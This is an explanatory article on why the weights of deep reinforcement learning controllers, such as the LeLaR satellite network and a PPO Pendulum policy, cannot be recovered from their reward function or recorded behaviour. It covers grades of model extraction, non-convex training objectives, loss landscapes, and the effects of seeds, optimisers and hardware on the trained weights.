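# Why deep reinforcement learning controllers are hard to recover from outputs alone

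## What a trained controller is and what an observer can see

A controller is a rule that turns the state of a system into an action. A car's cruise control, for example, uses the car's speed to set the throttle. Engineers still write most controllers by hand. In reinforcement learning, they instead write a reward function, which scores the controller's behavior, and an algorithm adjusts the controller by trial and error to raise the score. In deep reinforcement learning, the controller is a neural network, a long formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. People in the field call the controller a policy.

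Someone outside the team that trained the network may have the reward function, a record of the controller at work, or both. The problem of recovery is how much of the network they can work out from these.

The problem is now practical because such networks control real machines. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that on 30 October 2025 a network trained entirely in simulation turned a small satellite, InnoCube, to a commanded attitude. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), the LeLaR controller met its pointing criterion of 1° per axis in all seven repeated trials, while the satellite's standard controller met it in three of seven. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes another network, which steered NASA's free-flying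 Astrobee robot aboard the International Space Station.

InnoCube's standard controller computes a torque from the pointing error and the turning rate, using two gains and a scale factor for one axis. Anyone who knows the form of that control law could solve for the three numbers from a few recorded manoeuvres. InnoCube's other controller, the LeLaR network, takes 39 inputs, passes them through three layers of 64 units and outputs three wheel torques. A network of that shape has about 11,000 weights, few of which mean anything on their own.

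### A pendulum, its reward and its return

A smaller example is *Pendulum*, a standard test task from Gymnasium, a public library of simulated environments. A motor can twist a rod that pivots about one fixed end, and the controller has to swing the rod up and keep it balanced. The state s consists of cos β, sin β and the angular velocity, where β is the rod's angle from upright. The action a is a torque between −2 and 2 newton metres. The dynamics are the physical rule that gives the next state from the current state and the torque. Each run, or episode, starts at a random angle with a small random velocity and lasts 200 steps.

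At every step the controller earns the reward

r = −(β² + 0.1 × velocity² + 0.001 × torque²)

The highest reward per step is zero, when the rod stands upright and still with no torque. When the rod hangs motionless, the reward is −π², or about −9.87. Full torque lowers the reward by only 0.004, so a smooth balancing torque and a slightly jittery one score nearly the same.

The controller is the kind of network that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used for simulated robots in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, with two hidden layers of 64 units. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a vector of biases and applies the tanh function to the result. The last layer does the same without the tanh. With three inputs and one output, the network has 4,481 weights, including biases. θ denotes all the weights together, and π_θ(s) denotes the torque that the network gives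 in state s.

The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards. A discount factor γ, somewhat below one, shrinks each later reward: at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of an immediate one. Runs differ, because the starting position is random and the dynamics may be too, so training aims at the expected return:

J(θ) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Apart from the discount, this is the goal Murphy (2024) sets for the whole field in *Reinforcement Learning*, which is to choose the policy with the greatest expected sum of rewards. For the pendulum, J maps 4,481 numbers to a single number.

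### How training changes the weights

Most of the controllers discussed here come from policy-gradient methods, which estimate the direction in weight space that raises J and take a step that way. During training the network's output is only the centre of a bell-shaped distribution, and the algorithm draws the actual torque from that distribution at random. In similar states it therefore tries somewhat different torques. The update makes actions that led to high returns more probable and actions that led to low returns less so, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. In symbols, the estimated gradient is the average, over a batch of recorded steps, of

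∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) × Â

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability (strictly, the density) of action a in state s. The advantage  estimates how much better that action turned out than the controller's usual result from the same state.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a widely used version. It alternates between running the current network to collect a batch of steps and making several passes over that batch, adjusting the weights a little each time. Repeated passes over the same data can change the network too much, so PPO takes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and removes any gain from moving that ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Schulman and colleagues tested this limit, called clipping, on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score fell from 0.82 with clipping to −0.39 without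 it, mainly because one task went very badly.

According to its published settings, HumanCompatibleAI's *PPO Agent playing Pendulum-v1* was trained for 100,000 steps in total, using four copies of the pendulum running in parallel. Each batch contained 1,024 steps from each copy, and training made ten passes over every batch, for about 25 rounds of collecting data and adjusting the network. The finished network averages −189.25 per episode, while a rod that never left the bottom would score about −1,974.

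Stable-Baselines3's *PPO Agent playing Pendulum-v1*, from the makers of the training software, has an identical list. Neither list includes the random seed, the number that fixes every random draw in the run. The sample code on the second page also sets the discount factor to 0.98, while the list below it gives 0.9. These controllers are about as well documented as trained controllers get, but anyone trying to repeat either run exactly would still have to guess at least the seed.

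### The chain from reward to record

Between the reward function and the record of a controller at work lies a chain of five links, each of which produces the next.

| Link | For the pendulum | What an outsider can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and dynamics | The formula for r; the physics of the rod | Often a good part, from publications or from the evident purpose of the system |
| Training run | Optimiser, initial weights, seed, learning rate, stopping rule | Little, and seldom the seed |
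| Weights | The 4,481 numbers in θ | Nothing, unless the owner releases them |
| Input-output function | The torque for every possible state | Single values, for those who can submit inputs |
| Recorded behaviour | States and torques from actual runs | Much of it, subject to sampling and noise |

LeLaR is an unusually open case. Djebko and colleagues give the original network's reward formulas, the simulator's main parameters, a table of training settings and the telemetry from orbit. But several gaps remain. The simulator varied the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15% per axis, so the J that the team maximised is an average over many slightly different satellites. Training also took several runs. The team trained a first network, trained it further under a combined reward, and later adapted part of it to new safety limits with a revised reward.

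The telemetry is also incomplete. The control loop runs once a second, but the public data contain only one sample every two seconds. The network's inputs include the satellite's state one second earlier and the last wheel command, both of which fall between samples. An analyst would have to reconstruct them from the dynamics to match even one complete input with an output. The first manoeuvre lasted 390 seconds from the first command to the end of the steady period. This gives about 195 samples of three torques each, or fewer than 600 output values, for a network with 11,000 weights. That proportion is typical, although it proves nothing by itself.

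### Passive and querying observers

The person reading that telemetry is a passive observer, who records states and actions but cannot choose the states. The attacker in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (Sajid, Shen and Shoukry, 2023) is also a passive observer, but has imperfect knowledge of the reward and dynamics. A querying observer can choose the controller's inputs and record its outputs. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this capability *query access* in its glossary and defines it as issuing queries to a trained model and obtaining its "predictions or generations".

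The difference is larger for controllers than for most other networks. An image classifier behind a web service will accept any picture, but a controller inside a machine gets its inputs from sensors, and the machine's own motion determines what they register next. Some cases fall in between. InnoCube's operators set the starting attitude error for each manoeuvre, but the satellite and its controller together produced every later state. Someone who can push a real pendulum is in much the same position.

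Either observer may also have side information, such as the reward function, the dynamics, the architecture (the number and size of the layers and the squashing function), or any public training settings. Security researchers classify attackers by such knowledge. NIST (2025) uses "white-box" for full knowledge of a system, "black-box" for little or none, and "gray-box" for anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

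### Five grades of recovery

"Recovering the controller" can mean at least five things, from the most demanding to the least:

1. Exact weights: every number in θ, in its place.
2. Weights up to symmetry: θ, apart from changes that leave the network's function untouched, such as swapping two hidden units along with all their connections.
3. The function on every state within a stated error: a copy whose action differs from the original's by no more than a tolerance ψ anywhere in the state space, or in symbols max_s ‖π_copy(s) − π_θ(s)‖ ≤ ψ.
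4. Actions on visited states: a copy that matches the original in the states that the controller reaches when it runs in its normal environment.
5. Equal return: a copy that earns as much reward, by whatever actions.

The list adapts one that Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) made for classifiers in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. They call exact extraction a strawman because, in many kinds of network, different weights can compute the same function, so no amount of input-output data can identify the original. Below it they place functional equivalence (the same output on every input), fidelity (agreement on a chosen distribution of inputs) and task accuracy (doing the job as well, without necessarily making the same mistakes). For controllers, return replaces accuracy, and agreement needs a tolerance because actions are usually continuous.

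A copy that perfectly meets one grade also meets the less demanding ones, but it may not meet the more demanding ones. For example, when the rod hangs straight down, one network may start the swing to the left and another to the right. Because the pendulum is symmetric, they can earn exactly the same return even though their torques are opposite at every step. A copy can also match the original throughout ordinary runs and still differ in states those runs don't reach. The task allows angular velocities up to 8 radians per second, but episodes begin below 1, and a competent controller would rarely, if ever, need to pass the upright position at full speed, so the copy's torque in that state could be anything.

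The literature sometimes conflates these meanings. NIST, summarising Jagielski and colleagues, describes a functionally equivalent model as one that "achieves similar performance at the prediction task", which is much closer to what Jagielski and colleagues call task accuracy. By NIST's description, a copy that merely balances the pendulum would count as a recovered controller.

How much of a controller must be recovered depends on the purpose. Someone reproducing a published result can generally settle for equal return. An accident investigator without access to the weights wants to know what the controller would have commanded in the moments before a failure, and those states often lie outside the normal record. LeLaR's safety system, for example, switches the network off if the satellite turns faster than 20° per second, so the telemetry does not show what the network would have done next.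 An auditor who has to vouch for a controller in conditions it has not yet operated in needs to know its output in every state. Security analysts study what an attacker could recover, since a copied model can be stolen property or, as NIST notes, a step toward further attacks. Their work has mostly concerned other kinds of model, and the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that extraction attacks on deep reinforcement learning "remain limited".

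None of these people could work out the weights from the reward function alone, even if they had it exactly. Training is a non-convex optimisation in which J has many separate peaks and flat stretches over the space of weights, so runs with the same reward function can end at different weights. Where a run ends depends on settings that an outsider usually does not know.

Sajid and colleagues list the optimiser, the initial weights, the learning rates and the stopping rule among the unknowns. Even knowing all of these may not be enough to recover the controller. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment on copying a trained model in which the copyist had all of the training data and all of the hyperparameters (the training settings that a designer chooses). The best copy agreed with the original on 93.4% of inputs. Nobody copying a controller trained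 by reinforcement learning has the training data in advance, because the network generates them by acting during training.

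## Why one reward function allows many trained networks

### A reward with a single best controller

For some problems the reward function does determine the controller. One example is a system whose state is a single number, x, and whose next state is x + u, where u is the controller's action. Control engineers usually minimise a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. Here the cost of each step is x² + u², so the controller has to bring x to zero without using large actions. The objective is to minimise the undiscounted sum of these costs over infinitely many steps.

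This is the smallest example of a linear quadratic regulator, the textbook problem of controlling a linear system at the lowest quadratic cost. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, set out the standard solution. The lowest total cost from state x has the form Px², where P solves the Riccati equation. That equation sets the lowest cost from now on equal to the cost of the best next step plus the lowest cost from the state it leads to. For this system it becomes

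P = 1 + P − P² / (P + 1)

or simply P² = P + 1. The only positive solution is P = (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618. The best action is u = −[P/(P + 1)]x = −0.618x, which shrinks x to 0.382 of its value at every step.

Anyone who knows the dynamics and the cost can therefore compute this controller without ever watching it run. Its only weight is the gain, 0.618. For any other gain k, with u = −kx, the total cost from x = 1 is

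C(k) = (1 + k²) / (2k − k²)

when k lies between 0 and 2, and infinite otherwise. The graph of C is a single bowl with its lowest point at 0.618. Gradient descent with small steps ends at that number from any starting gain in the range.

### The same controller as a network

Now write the controller as a neural network with two hidden units. Each is a ReLU, a unit that passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

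u = v₁ ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ ReLU(w₂x)

With input weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, −1) and output weights (v₁, v₂) = (−0.618, 0.618), the first unit is active when x is positive and the second when x is negative. Together they output −0.618x for every x. Swapping the two units changes the input weights to (−1, 1) and the output weights to (0.618, −0.618), but the function stays the same.

Halfway between these two sets of weights, all four numbers are zero. That network always outputs zero, so x never moves from 1 and the total cost is infinite. On a convex cost surface, the cost midway between two points never exceeds their average cost. Here both endpoints have a cost of 1.618, so the surface is not convex. The same task's cost was convex in the gain k, so the non-convexity comes entirely from writing the controller as a network.

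Training can also get stuck. With a discount factor of 0.99, which keeps all costs finite, doing nothing from x = 1 now costs 100, and the best gain moves slightly, to 0.615. If both input weights are positive, both units respond to positive x and neither responds to negative x. Gradient descent can tune the weights until the gain on the positive side is 0.615, but then it stops, because no small change to any weight makes a unit respond to negative x. The resulting network costs about 1.6 from x = 1 and 100 from x = −1. It is a local optimum, but far worse than the best network.

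If the input weights start at random values, positive or negative with equal probability, half of all starting points leave one side of zero without a unit. In a layer of 64 units, this is too unlikely to matter. But wider networks have many more optima, because any two of their units can be swapped. A later section covers such symmetries.

### Several best policies for one reward

Even before anyone chooses a network, a reward can have more than one best policy, as with the pendulum's left and right swing-ups.

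Two best policies also imply infinitely many more, at least when the policy may choose actions at random. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, show how to build them for problems with finitely many states and actions in which every policy keeps returning to every state. Let μ₁(s) and μ₂(s) be the long-run shares of time that policies π₁ and π₂ spend in state s. For any α between 0 and 1, define

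π_α(a | s) = [α μ₁(s) π₁(a | s) + (1 − α) μ₂(s) π₂(a | s)] / [α μ₁(s) + (1 − α) μ₂(s)]

The average reward depends linearly on how often a policy takes each action in each state, and the formula mixes those frequencies in the proportions α and 1 − α. The average reward of π_α is therefore the same mixture of the average rewards of π₁ and π₂. If π₁ and π₂ are both optimal, so is every π_α. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a designer could use this freedom to pick a policy that saves energy or is easier to build. An outsider who knows only the reward cannot tell which policy the designer picked.

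A reward function also doesn't constrain how a network behaves in situations that never occur in training. Suppose every training run of the two-unit network starts at a positive x. Under the best gain, x shrinks but never changes sign, so the second unit is never active, and its output weight could be 0.618 or 600 without changing the return.

Disturbances matter in the same way, as Sznaier and Bozdag (2025) show in *Challenges in Model Agnostic Controller Learning for Unstable Systems*. In their system, any deviation grows by 10% per step unless the controller corrects it, and the controller must make the output follow a pulse-shaped command. For a pulse of height 1, the lowest tracking error is about 1.56 among linear controllers that keep the whole loop stable. Minimising tracking error alone lowers this to about 1.41. A network with two ReLU units, optimised by direct numerical search,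 also reached about 1.41, but the system's output grew without bound when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the network's actions.

Sznaier and Bozdag prove that every continuous, finite-memory controller that reaches the lower figure has this flaw. Adding slight noise to the action during training removed the flaw but made tracking about 25% worse. Noise on the command had not helped in an earlier linear version of the experiment. Two teams could publish the same tracking cost for controllers that respond to a disturbance in opposite ways, because only one team added noise to the actions during training. Strictly, the noise changes J, so an outsider needs to know the disturbances as well as the reward formula to have J.

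### Local optima and flat regions

The two-unit network got stuck because a unit was missing where the task needed one. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with a single weight and no network. There are two states, left and right. Staying in the left state carries a penalty of 1 per step, staying in the right state carries none, and moving between them carries a penalty of 2. The controller's weight, θ, is the probability of choosing "right" in either state.

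When the discount factor is above one half, the best policy always chooses right, so θ = 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start in the left state, the expected total cost works out as

1 + θ + 9(1 + 2θ − 3θ²)

This is 10 at θ = 0, rises to about 13.3 near θ = 0.35, and then falls to 2 at θ = 1. Gradient descent from any start below this peak therefore settles at θ = 0, where the value is five times the minimum. A controller that chooses right only occasionally is penalized for crossing over and soon penalized again for coming back, so a small step toward the best policy makes performance worse.

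Flat regions are a separate problem, and they arise most easily when rewards are sparse, meaning that nearly all states and actions give no reward. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a chain of states with a single reward at the far end. If the chain has 50 steps and an untrained controller takes the right action at each one half the time, it gets through without a wrong turn about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The gradient is therefore tiny, and in practice every recorded return is zero, so the returns give no direction for improving the controller.

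A controller can also reach a nearly flat region of the training objective by becoming too certain of its actions too early. Many policies turn action scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. Once one action has a probability near 1, even large changes to the scores barely alter the probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the gradient can then become vanishingly small, even when the policy is far from optimal.

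The reward can also be flat at its maximum. CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, gives one point for each step the pole stays up, to a fixed limit. Every controller that never drops the pole earns the same maximum, however smoothly it moves the cart.

### When every critical point is optimal

Over the past decade, theorists have found important classes of non-convex problem in which gradient methods do reach the best policy, so the result of training is not always as unpredictable as these examples might suggest.

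Fazel and colleagues proved this for the linear quadratic regulator with any number of dimensions, where the gain becomes a matrix K. They first show that the problem is not convex even without a network. In a three-dimensional example, each of two gain matrices brings any state to zero within three steps, yet the average of the two makes some deviations grow by a factor of √5 at every step. Nevertheless, the cost satisfies

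C(K) − C(K\*) ≤ λ ‖∇C(K)‖²

where K\* is the best gain and λ is a constant that depends on the problem. If the gradient on the right is zero, then the gap on the left must be zero too. Every critical point, meaning every K at which the gradient vanishes, is therefore optimal. This property is called gradient domination.

The theorem requires starting states that vary in every direction of the state space and an initial gain that already stabilises the system. In the one-dimensional example, the initial k must be between 0 and 2. Under these conditions, gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches K\*, and versions that estimate the gradient from simulated runs get as close to K\* as desired. *Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) extends global convergence to systems close to this class. For the linear quadratic regulator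 itself, K\* is also unique, so runs that converge reach the same gain regardless of the initial gain and random seed. This is about the best case for an outsider, who can compute K\* from the cost and the dynamics.

Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar result for tabular policies, which store a separate probability for each action in each state. The return is not concave in these probabilities, but it satisfies a form of gradient domination. Their bound weakens when the starting states in training poorly cover the states that the best policy visits. They also show that, with exact gradients, the natural policy gradient method needs at most 2/[(1 − γ)²ε] updates to come within ε of the best return, however many states there are. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 1, that is 20,000 updates.

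Bhandari and Russo explain what such problems have in common, using policy improvement, a classical step that picks the best action in each state on the assumption that the old policy takes over afterwards. Apart from some technical requirements, they need two conditions:

1. The set of available policies is closed under policy improvement. That is, improving any policy in the set gives another policy in the set.
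2. The one-step problem of finding the improved policy has no inferior critical points of its own.

Together these guarantee that every critical point of the full problem is optimal. The result covers linear quadratic control, tabular policies, and certain stopping and inventory problems.

The two-state example fails the first condition. Policy improvement turns "always go left" into "stay where you are", which a single probability shared by both states cannot express. Giving each state its own probability removes the trap, as long as training starts in both states.

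The two-unit network fails the second condition. It can represent any gain for positive x and any gain for negative x, and improving such a policy gives another of the same kind. But when no unit responds to negative x, the gradient there is zero in the one-step problem, just as it is in the full problem. The all-zero network is another counterexample, because each weight acts only through another weight that is zero. Its gradient is therefore zero, even though its cost from x = 1 is 100 and the best network's is about 1.6.

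Agarwal and colleagues give weaker guarantees for neural policies in general. These guarantees compare the trained policy with the best one the network can represent, and they include error terms for how well the network fits the values it has to estimate and how well training covers the relevant states.

### Why the best return does not identify the weights

Even if training reaches the best possible return, knowing this may not be enough to identify the solution it found. Gradient domination describes how high the critical points are, but not how many there are. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with a function of two variables whose gradient vanishes at exactly two points in its domain, both global maxima and far apart. A perfect optimiser would always reach one of them, but someone who knew only that it had reached the maximum couldn't tell which.

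They also give a volcano-shaped function whose highest points form a connected ring, but whose crater has an inferior critical point at its centre. Whether the best weights are connected is therefore a separate question from whether inferior critical points exist.

In large networks, the best weights often form connected sets. Adding a unit to the two-unit network shows how. With only two units, no path of equally good weights leads from the original network to the swapped one. For the units to exchange roles, both input weights must change sign, and when the first one reaches zero, no unit covers one side of the state space. A third unit, starting with an output weight of zero, can gradually replace the first while the total gain stays fixed. The first unit then has no effect on the output, so its input weight can change sign freely, and it can replace the second unit. A few more moves of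 this kind complete the swap. The controller computes −0.618x throughout, so the two formerly isolated solutions are now part of a continuous family.

Zeng and colleagues prove a general theorem of this type. For a certain class of networks and any given return, all the weights that achieve at least that return form one connected set. The theorem requires a finite number of states, a first layer with at least twice as many units as there are states, and later layers that become steadily narrower. The hidden units must be of a type such as leaky ReLU, whose output can take any value and always rises with the input, which rules out both tanh and the plain ReLU. If someone divided the pendulum's angles and velocities into a grid of 100 by 100, the theorem would require a first layer of at least 20,000 units. The pendulum controller's first layer has 64 units, and they use tanh, so the theorem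 does not apply to it, although connected families may still exist there.

Connectedness helps an engineer because good solutions joined by a path are not separated by regions of poor performance, but it doesn't make it any easier to recover the trained network from the reward. If the optima were isolated, an outsider could at least hope to list the candidates, which is impossible when they form a continuous family.

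Training a softmax policy may never reach a final set of weights. Agarwal and colleagues note that in the tabular case the best policy is deterministic, but softmax gives an action a probability of exactly 1 only in the limit of infinite weights. Training can approach the best return forever while the weights keep growing, so the finished controller's weights depend on when somebody stopped the run.

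### How rough real training objectives are

The theory does not establish what J looks like for the networks that people train. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) mapped it for 27 standard tasks: five simple control problems, ten simulated robots and twelve Atari games. They trained a controller with PPO on each task and took the best weights from the run. They then varied those weights along two random directions, scaled to the size of the weights in each part of the network, and measured the average return at each point on the resulting grid.

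Such maps take a lot of computation. The one for Pendulum has 961 points, with at least 200,000 simulated steps each. The total is about 190 million steps, roughly 1,900 times as many as HumanCompatibleAI used to train its Pendulum controller.

The simple control tasks generally have broad peaks, often as wide as the whole map. CartPole, MountainCar and InvertedPendulum have large plateaus at the highest reward, so many different weights score equally well. Among the Atari games with sparse rewards, by contrast, *Pitfall!* is mostly flat with a few deep pits, and *Private Eye* has a large region of zero reward with a much higher peak far from where training ended. The maps for *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Solaris* and *Venture* show nearby higher points that training missed.

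Sullivan and colleagues repeated the procedure 18 times for each of four tasks, with a new random seed each time, and the maps for a given task looked very similar. This suggests that different runs end in similar surroundings, but it does not show that they end at the same weights, because two identical peaks in different parts of weight space would produce the same map.

Random directions can also miss the gradient, the direction that matters most to training. When Sullivan and colleagues moved along the gradient instead, they often found cliffs, where the return stays level or rises briefly and then collapses. They counted a point as a cliff if the return fell by at least half within a short fixed distance and the fall was at least a quarter of the range of returns seen in that task. Cliffs appeared occasionally in almost every task.

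To check whether the cliffs affect training, they chose 12 sets of weights next to a cliff and 12 that were not. They trained from each set for just 2,048 steps and compared the average return over 1,000 episodes before and after. They did this with PPO and with A2C, an older policy-gradient method without PPO's clipping, under eight combinations of learning rate and batch length.

| Method | Change in return next to a cliff | Change in return elsewhere |
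|---|---|---|
| A2C | −0.3% to −8.5% | −0.3% to +4.4%, a gain in seven of eight settings |
| PPO | −0.2% to +0.1% | −0.4% to +0.4% |

A2C lost return next to cliffs under every setting, so the cliffs are not just an artefact of the plots. PPO avoided these losses, but it also gained almost nothing away from the cliffs, so its updates may simply have changed the network very little. Sullivan and colleagues did not isolate which part of PPO makes the difference. They also deliberately included untuned learning rates, so their experiment shows that a single update can move a network into a much worse region, but not how often this happens in a well-tuned run.

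Other measurements show smoother surfaces. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) compares networks trained to control simulated walkers and hoppers, using PPO or another common algorithm, SAC, with trajectory optimisation, which searches directly for the best torque at every time step. Around the optima each method found, the surfaces for the networks were almost spherical, with far fewer separate peaks than those for trajectory optimisation. The two studies are compatible, since a surface can be smooth around a good solution and still have cliffs on the way there. In the Hopper task, for example, Sullivan and colleagues found that the return dropped sharply along the gradient and much more gently along a random direction.

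*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) describes a more extreme kind of roughness, in which J has no gradient at all. It comes from chaos in the controlled system. Suppose two runs start a tiny distance apart and the distance grows like e^(λt), where t is the number of steps and λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If the runs separate faster than discounting shrinks their difference, that is, if λ > −log γ, then J may be too jagged to have a gradient. At γ = 0.9 the distance has to grow by more than about 11% per step, but at γ = 0.99, a very common choice, about 1% is enough.

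For controllers without random actions, Wang and colleagues prove that a small change in the weights alters J by at most a constant times

‖θ′ − θ‖^p, with p = −log γ / λ

An ordinary smooth function has p = 1. If the distance between nearby runs doubles every ten steps and γ = 0.99, then p is about 0.15. Making a change in the weights a million times smaller then makes the guaranteed limit on the change in J only about seven times smaller. This is a worst case, and some costs, such as a constant one, give a smooth J whatever the dynamics.

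Wang and colleagues then tested three simulated systems using small networks with random weights, adding noise of various sizes to the weights and measuring how much J varied. If J is smooth, its variance should shrink at least as fast as the square of the noise size, which gives a slope of about 2 on a logarithmic plot. The slope for an inverted pendulum was 1.98. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, they estimated p at about 0.43, well below 1. The hopper, a one-legged robot, also had a slope far below 2, and its surface grew rougher as the discount factor rose from 0.8 to 0.99.

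These tests used random weights, which is where training begins, so they do not show what J looks like around a trained controller. The theorem also concerns infinitely long runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that J always has a gradient over a finite run with smooth dynamics, although the gradient may be so large and variable that it does little to help training.

The roughness matters to an outsider as well as to the training algorithm. Someone who knows J exactly might try to find the weights by solving for where its gradient is zero. That equation may be meaningless for a chaotic system, and it has a great many solutions for a smoother one such as the pendulum.

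## How initialisation, random seed, optimiser and learning rate select the weights

When J has several peaks, the settings of the training run decide which one the network ends up on. A single weight is enough to show how. Let

J(θ) = −(θ² − 1)²

This function has two equally high peaks, at θ = −1 and θ = +1, and a valley between them at θ = 0. Gradient ascent repeatedly moves θ uphill:

θ ← θ + η × 4θ(1 − θ²)

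Here 4θ(1 − θ²) is the slope of J, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Suppose training starts at θ = 1.6. With η = 0.05, the first step moves θ to 1.10, and later steps converge to +1. With η = 0.2, the first step is four times as long and carries θ across the valley to −0.40, from which later steps converge to −1.

The starting point also affects where training ends. With η = 0.2, a start at 1.4 leads to +1, a start at 1.6 leads to −1, and a start at 1.85 leads to +1 again, because θ crosses the valley twice. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, can also change the outcome. Adam, a common choice in deep reinforcement learning, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so its first step has length η however steep the slope is. From 1.6 with η = 0.2, Adam moves to 1.4 and settles at +1, whereas plain gradient ascent with the same η goes to −1.

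In reinforcement learning, the slope is estimated from random runs. At θ = 0.02 the true slope is 0.08, which points toward +1. If the estimate is too low by 0.5, a step with η = 0.05 takes θ to −0.001, just across the bottom of the valley, and accurate steps from there lead to −1.

To tell +1 from −1, someone who knows J exactly would still need the starting point, the optimiser, the step size and the noise.

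### One PPO run, step by step

For a given reward function and dynamics, any training run amounts to a map from settings to weights:

θ_final = T(θ₀, ξ, h, c)

Here θ₀ denotes the initial weights, ξ all other random draws, h the chosen settings (such as the optimiser, learning rate and stopping rule), and c the software and hardware. The random seed normally generates both θ₀ and ξ.

The pendulum controller was trained in about 25 rounds of 4,096 steps, with ten passes over each round's data, and T includes many details of how that training was done. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) documents what OpenAI's official PPO code does in such a run, including many details that the original PPO paper leaves out.

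Before the first step, the code sets the network's weights at random and its biases to zero. The weights in each layer form random vectors at right angles to one another. Those in the last layer are very small, so the initial torque is close to zero in every state. The pendulum network starts with 4,352 random weights and 129 zero biases. A second network of about the same size, the value network, starts from its own random weights. It estimates returns and so affects every advantage Â, but it is not part of the finished controller.

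The code samples exploration noise while collecting data. The whole run uses about 102,400 random torques, plus a random starting angle and velocity for each of about 512 episodes.

For robot tasks, the official code also normalises the inputs. It shifts and rescales each state using running statistics of all the states so far, and it rescales the rewards in a similar way. The same weights give different torques under different statistics, so recovering such a controller requires the statistics as well as the weights.

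The code then shuffles the 4,096 steps, splits them into minibatches and updates the weights after each one. The order of the minibatches affects the final weights. Suppose the gradient for a weight θ is 1 − θ on one minibatch and −1 − θ on another. Starting from θ = 0 with a step size of 0.5, taking the first minibatch before the second leads to −0.25, and the reverse order leads to +0.25. With minibatches of 64 steps, the pendulum run would make about 16,000 updates, in an order set by 250 random shuffles.

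The updates also depend on past gradients, because Adam stores a running average of them and another of their squares for every weight. Two runs that reached the same weights with different stored averages would have different weights after the next update. Adam's ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero, can also matter. The official code sets it to 10⁻⁵, while the default in PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, is 10⁻⁸. If a weight's gradient stays at 10⁻⁵, an ε of 10⁻⁵ halves the weight's steps, while an ε of 10⁻⁸ leaves them almost unchanged.

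For simulated robots, the learning rate falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero over the planned length of the run. A run planned for 100,000 steps and one planned for 200,000 therefore use different learning rates from the second round on, even if both stop at the same point.

Hardware can affect the weights through rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its last digits. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. PyTorch's documentation warns that different routines for the same operation add numbers in different orders, so their results differ even on identical inputs. *Reproducibility and Determinism*, part of the manual for the robot simulator Isaac Lab, says that results for rigid bodies are identical on the same hardware and software version but can vary across hardware.

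In a system where the distance between nearby runs doubles every ten steps, a rounding error of one part in ten million grows to the size of the state in about 230 steps. From then on, the two runs collect different data.

### How early weights choose later data

A network that learns to classify images from a fixed collection sees the same images whatever its weights are. The seed changes their order but not their content. In reinforcement learning, the weights after round k generate the data for round k + 1:

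θ_k → data from running π_θk → θ_(k+1) → data from running π_θ(k+1) → …

Suppose the pendulum's first batch happens to contain a few more successful swings to the left than to the right. The update makes the torques that produced those swings more probable, so the next batch has more leftward swings to learn from. The controller may settle on starting to the left even though the reward favours neither direction.

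There is some evidence that this feedback makes training less predictable. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 networks per task, changing only the seed. They measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of results as a share of the possible range. The gap was at most 5% in their image-classification experiments. Over the last 100,000 steps of training on 21 simulated control tasks, it averaged 33% for PPO and 25% for SAC. But the control tasks differ from image classification in many ways besides the feedback.

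Reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset is a closer comparison. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports "small" seed variance for four such methods, with averages of 0.0025 to 0.0043 in each environment, which correspond to standard deviations of about 5 to 7 percentage points in the success rate. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles would be 16 to 22 points, not far below SAC's 25%. Some sensitivity to the seed evidently remains even when fixing the data removes the feedback.

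### What the seed alone can change

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten networks to make HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, run. They used TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, and changed only the seed. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. The groups differed significantly on a standard test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016) although all ten runs used the same procedure, so even an average of five runs can mislead.

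*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studied sources of randomness separately, and *Let's Play Again* (2019) examined variability in single trained networks, which it calls "seeded models".

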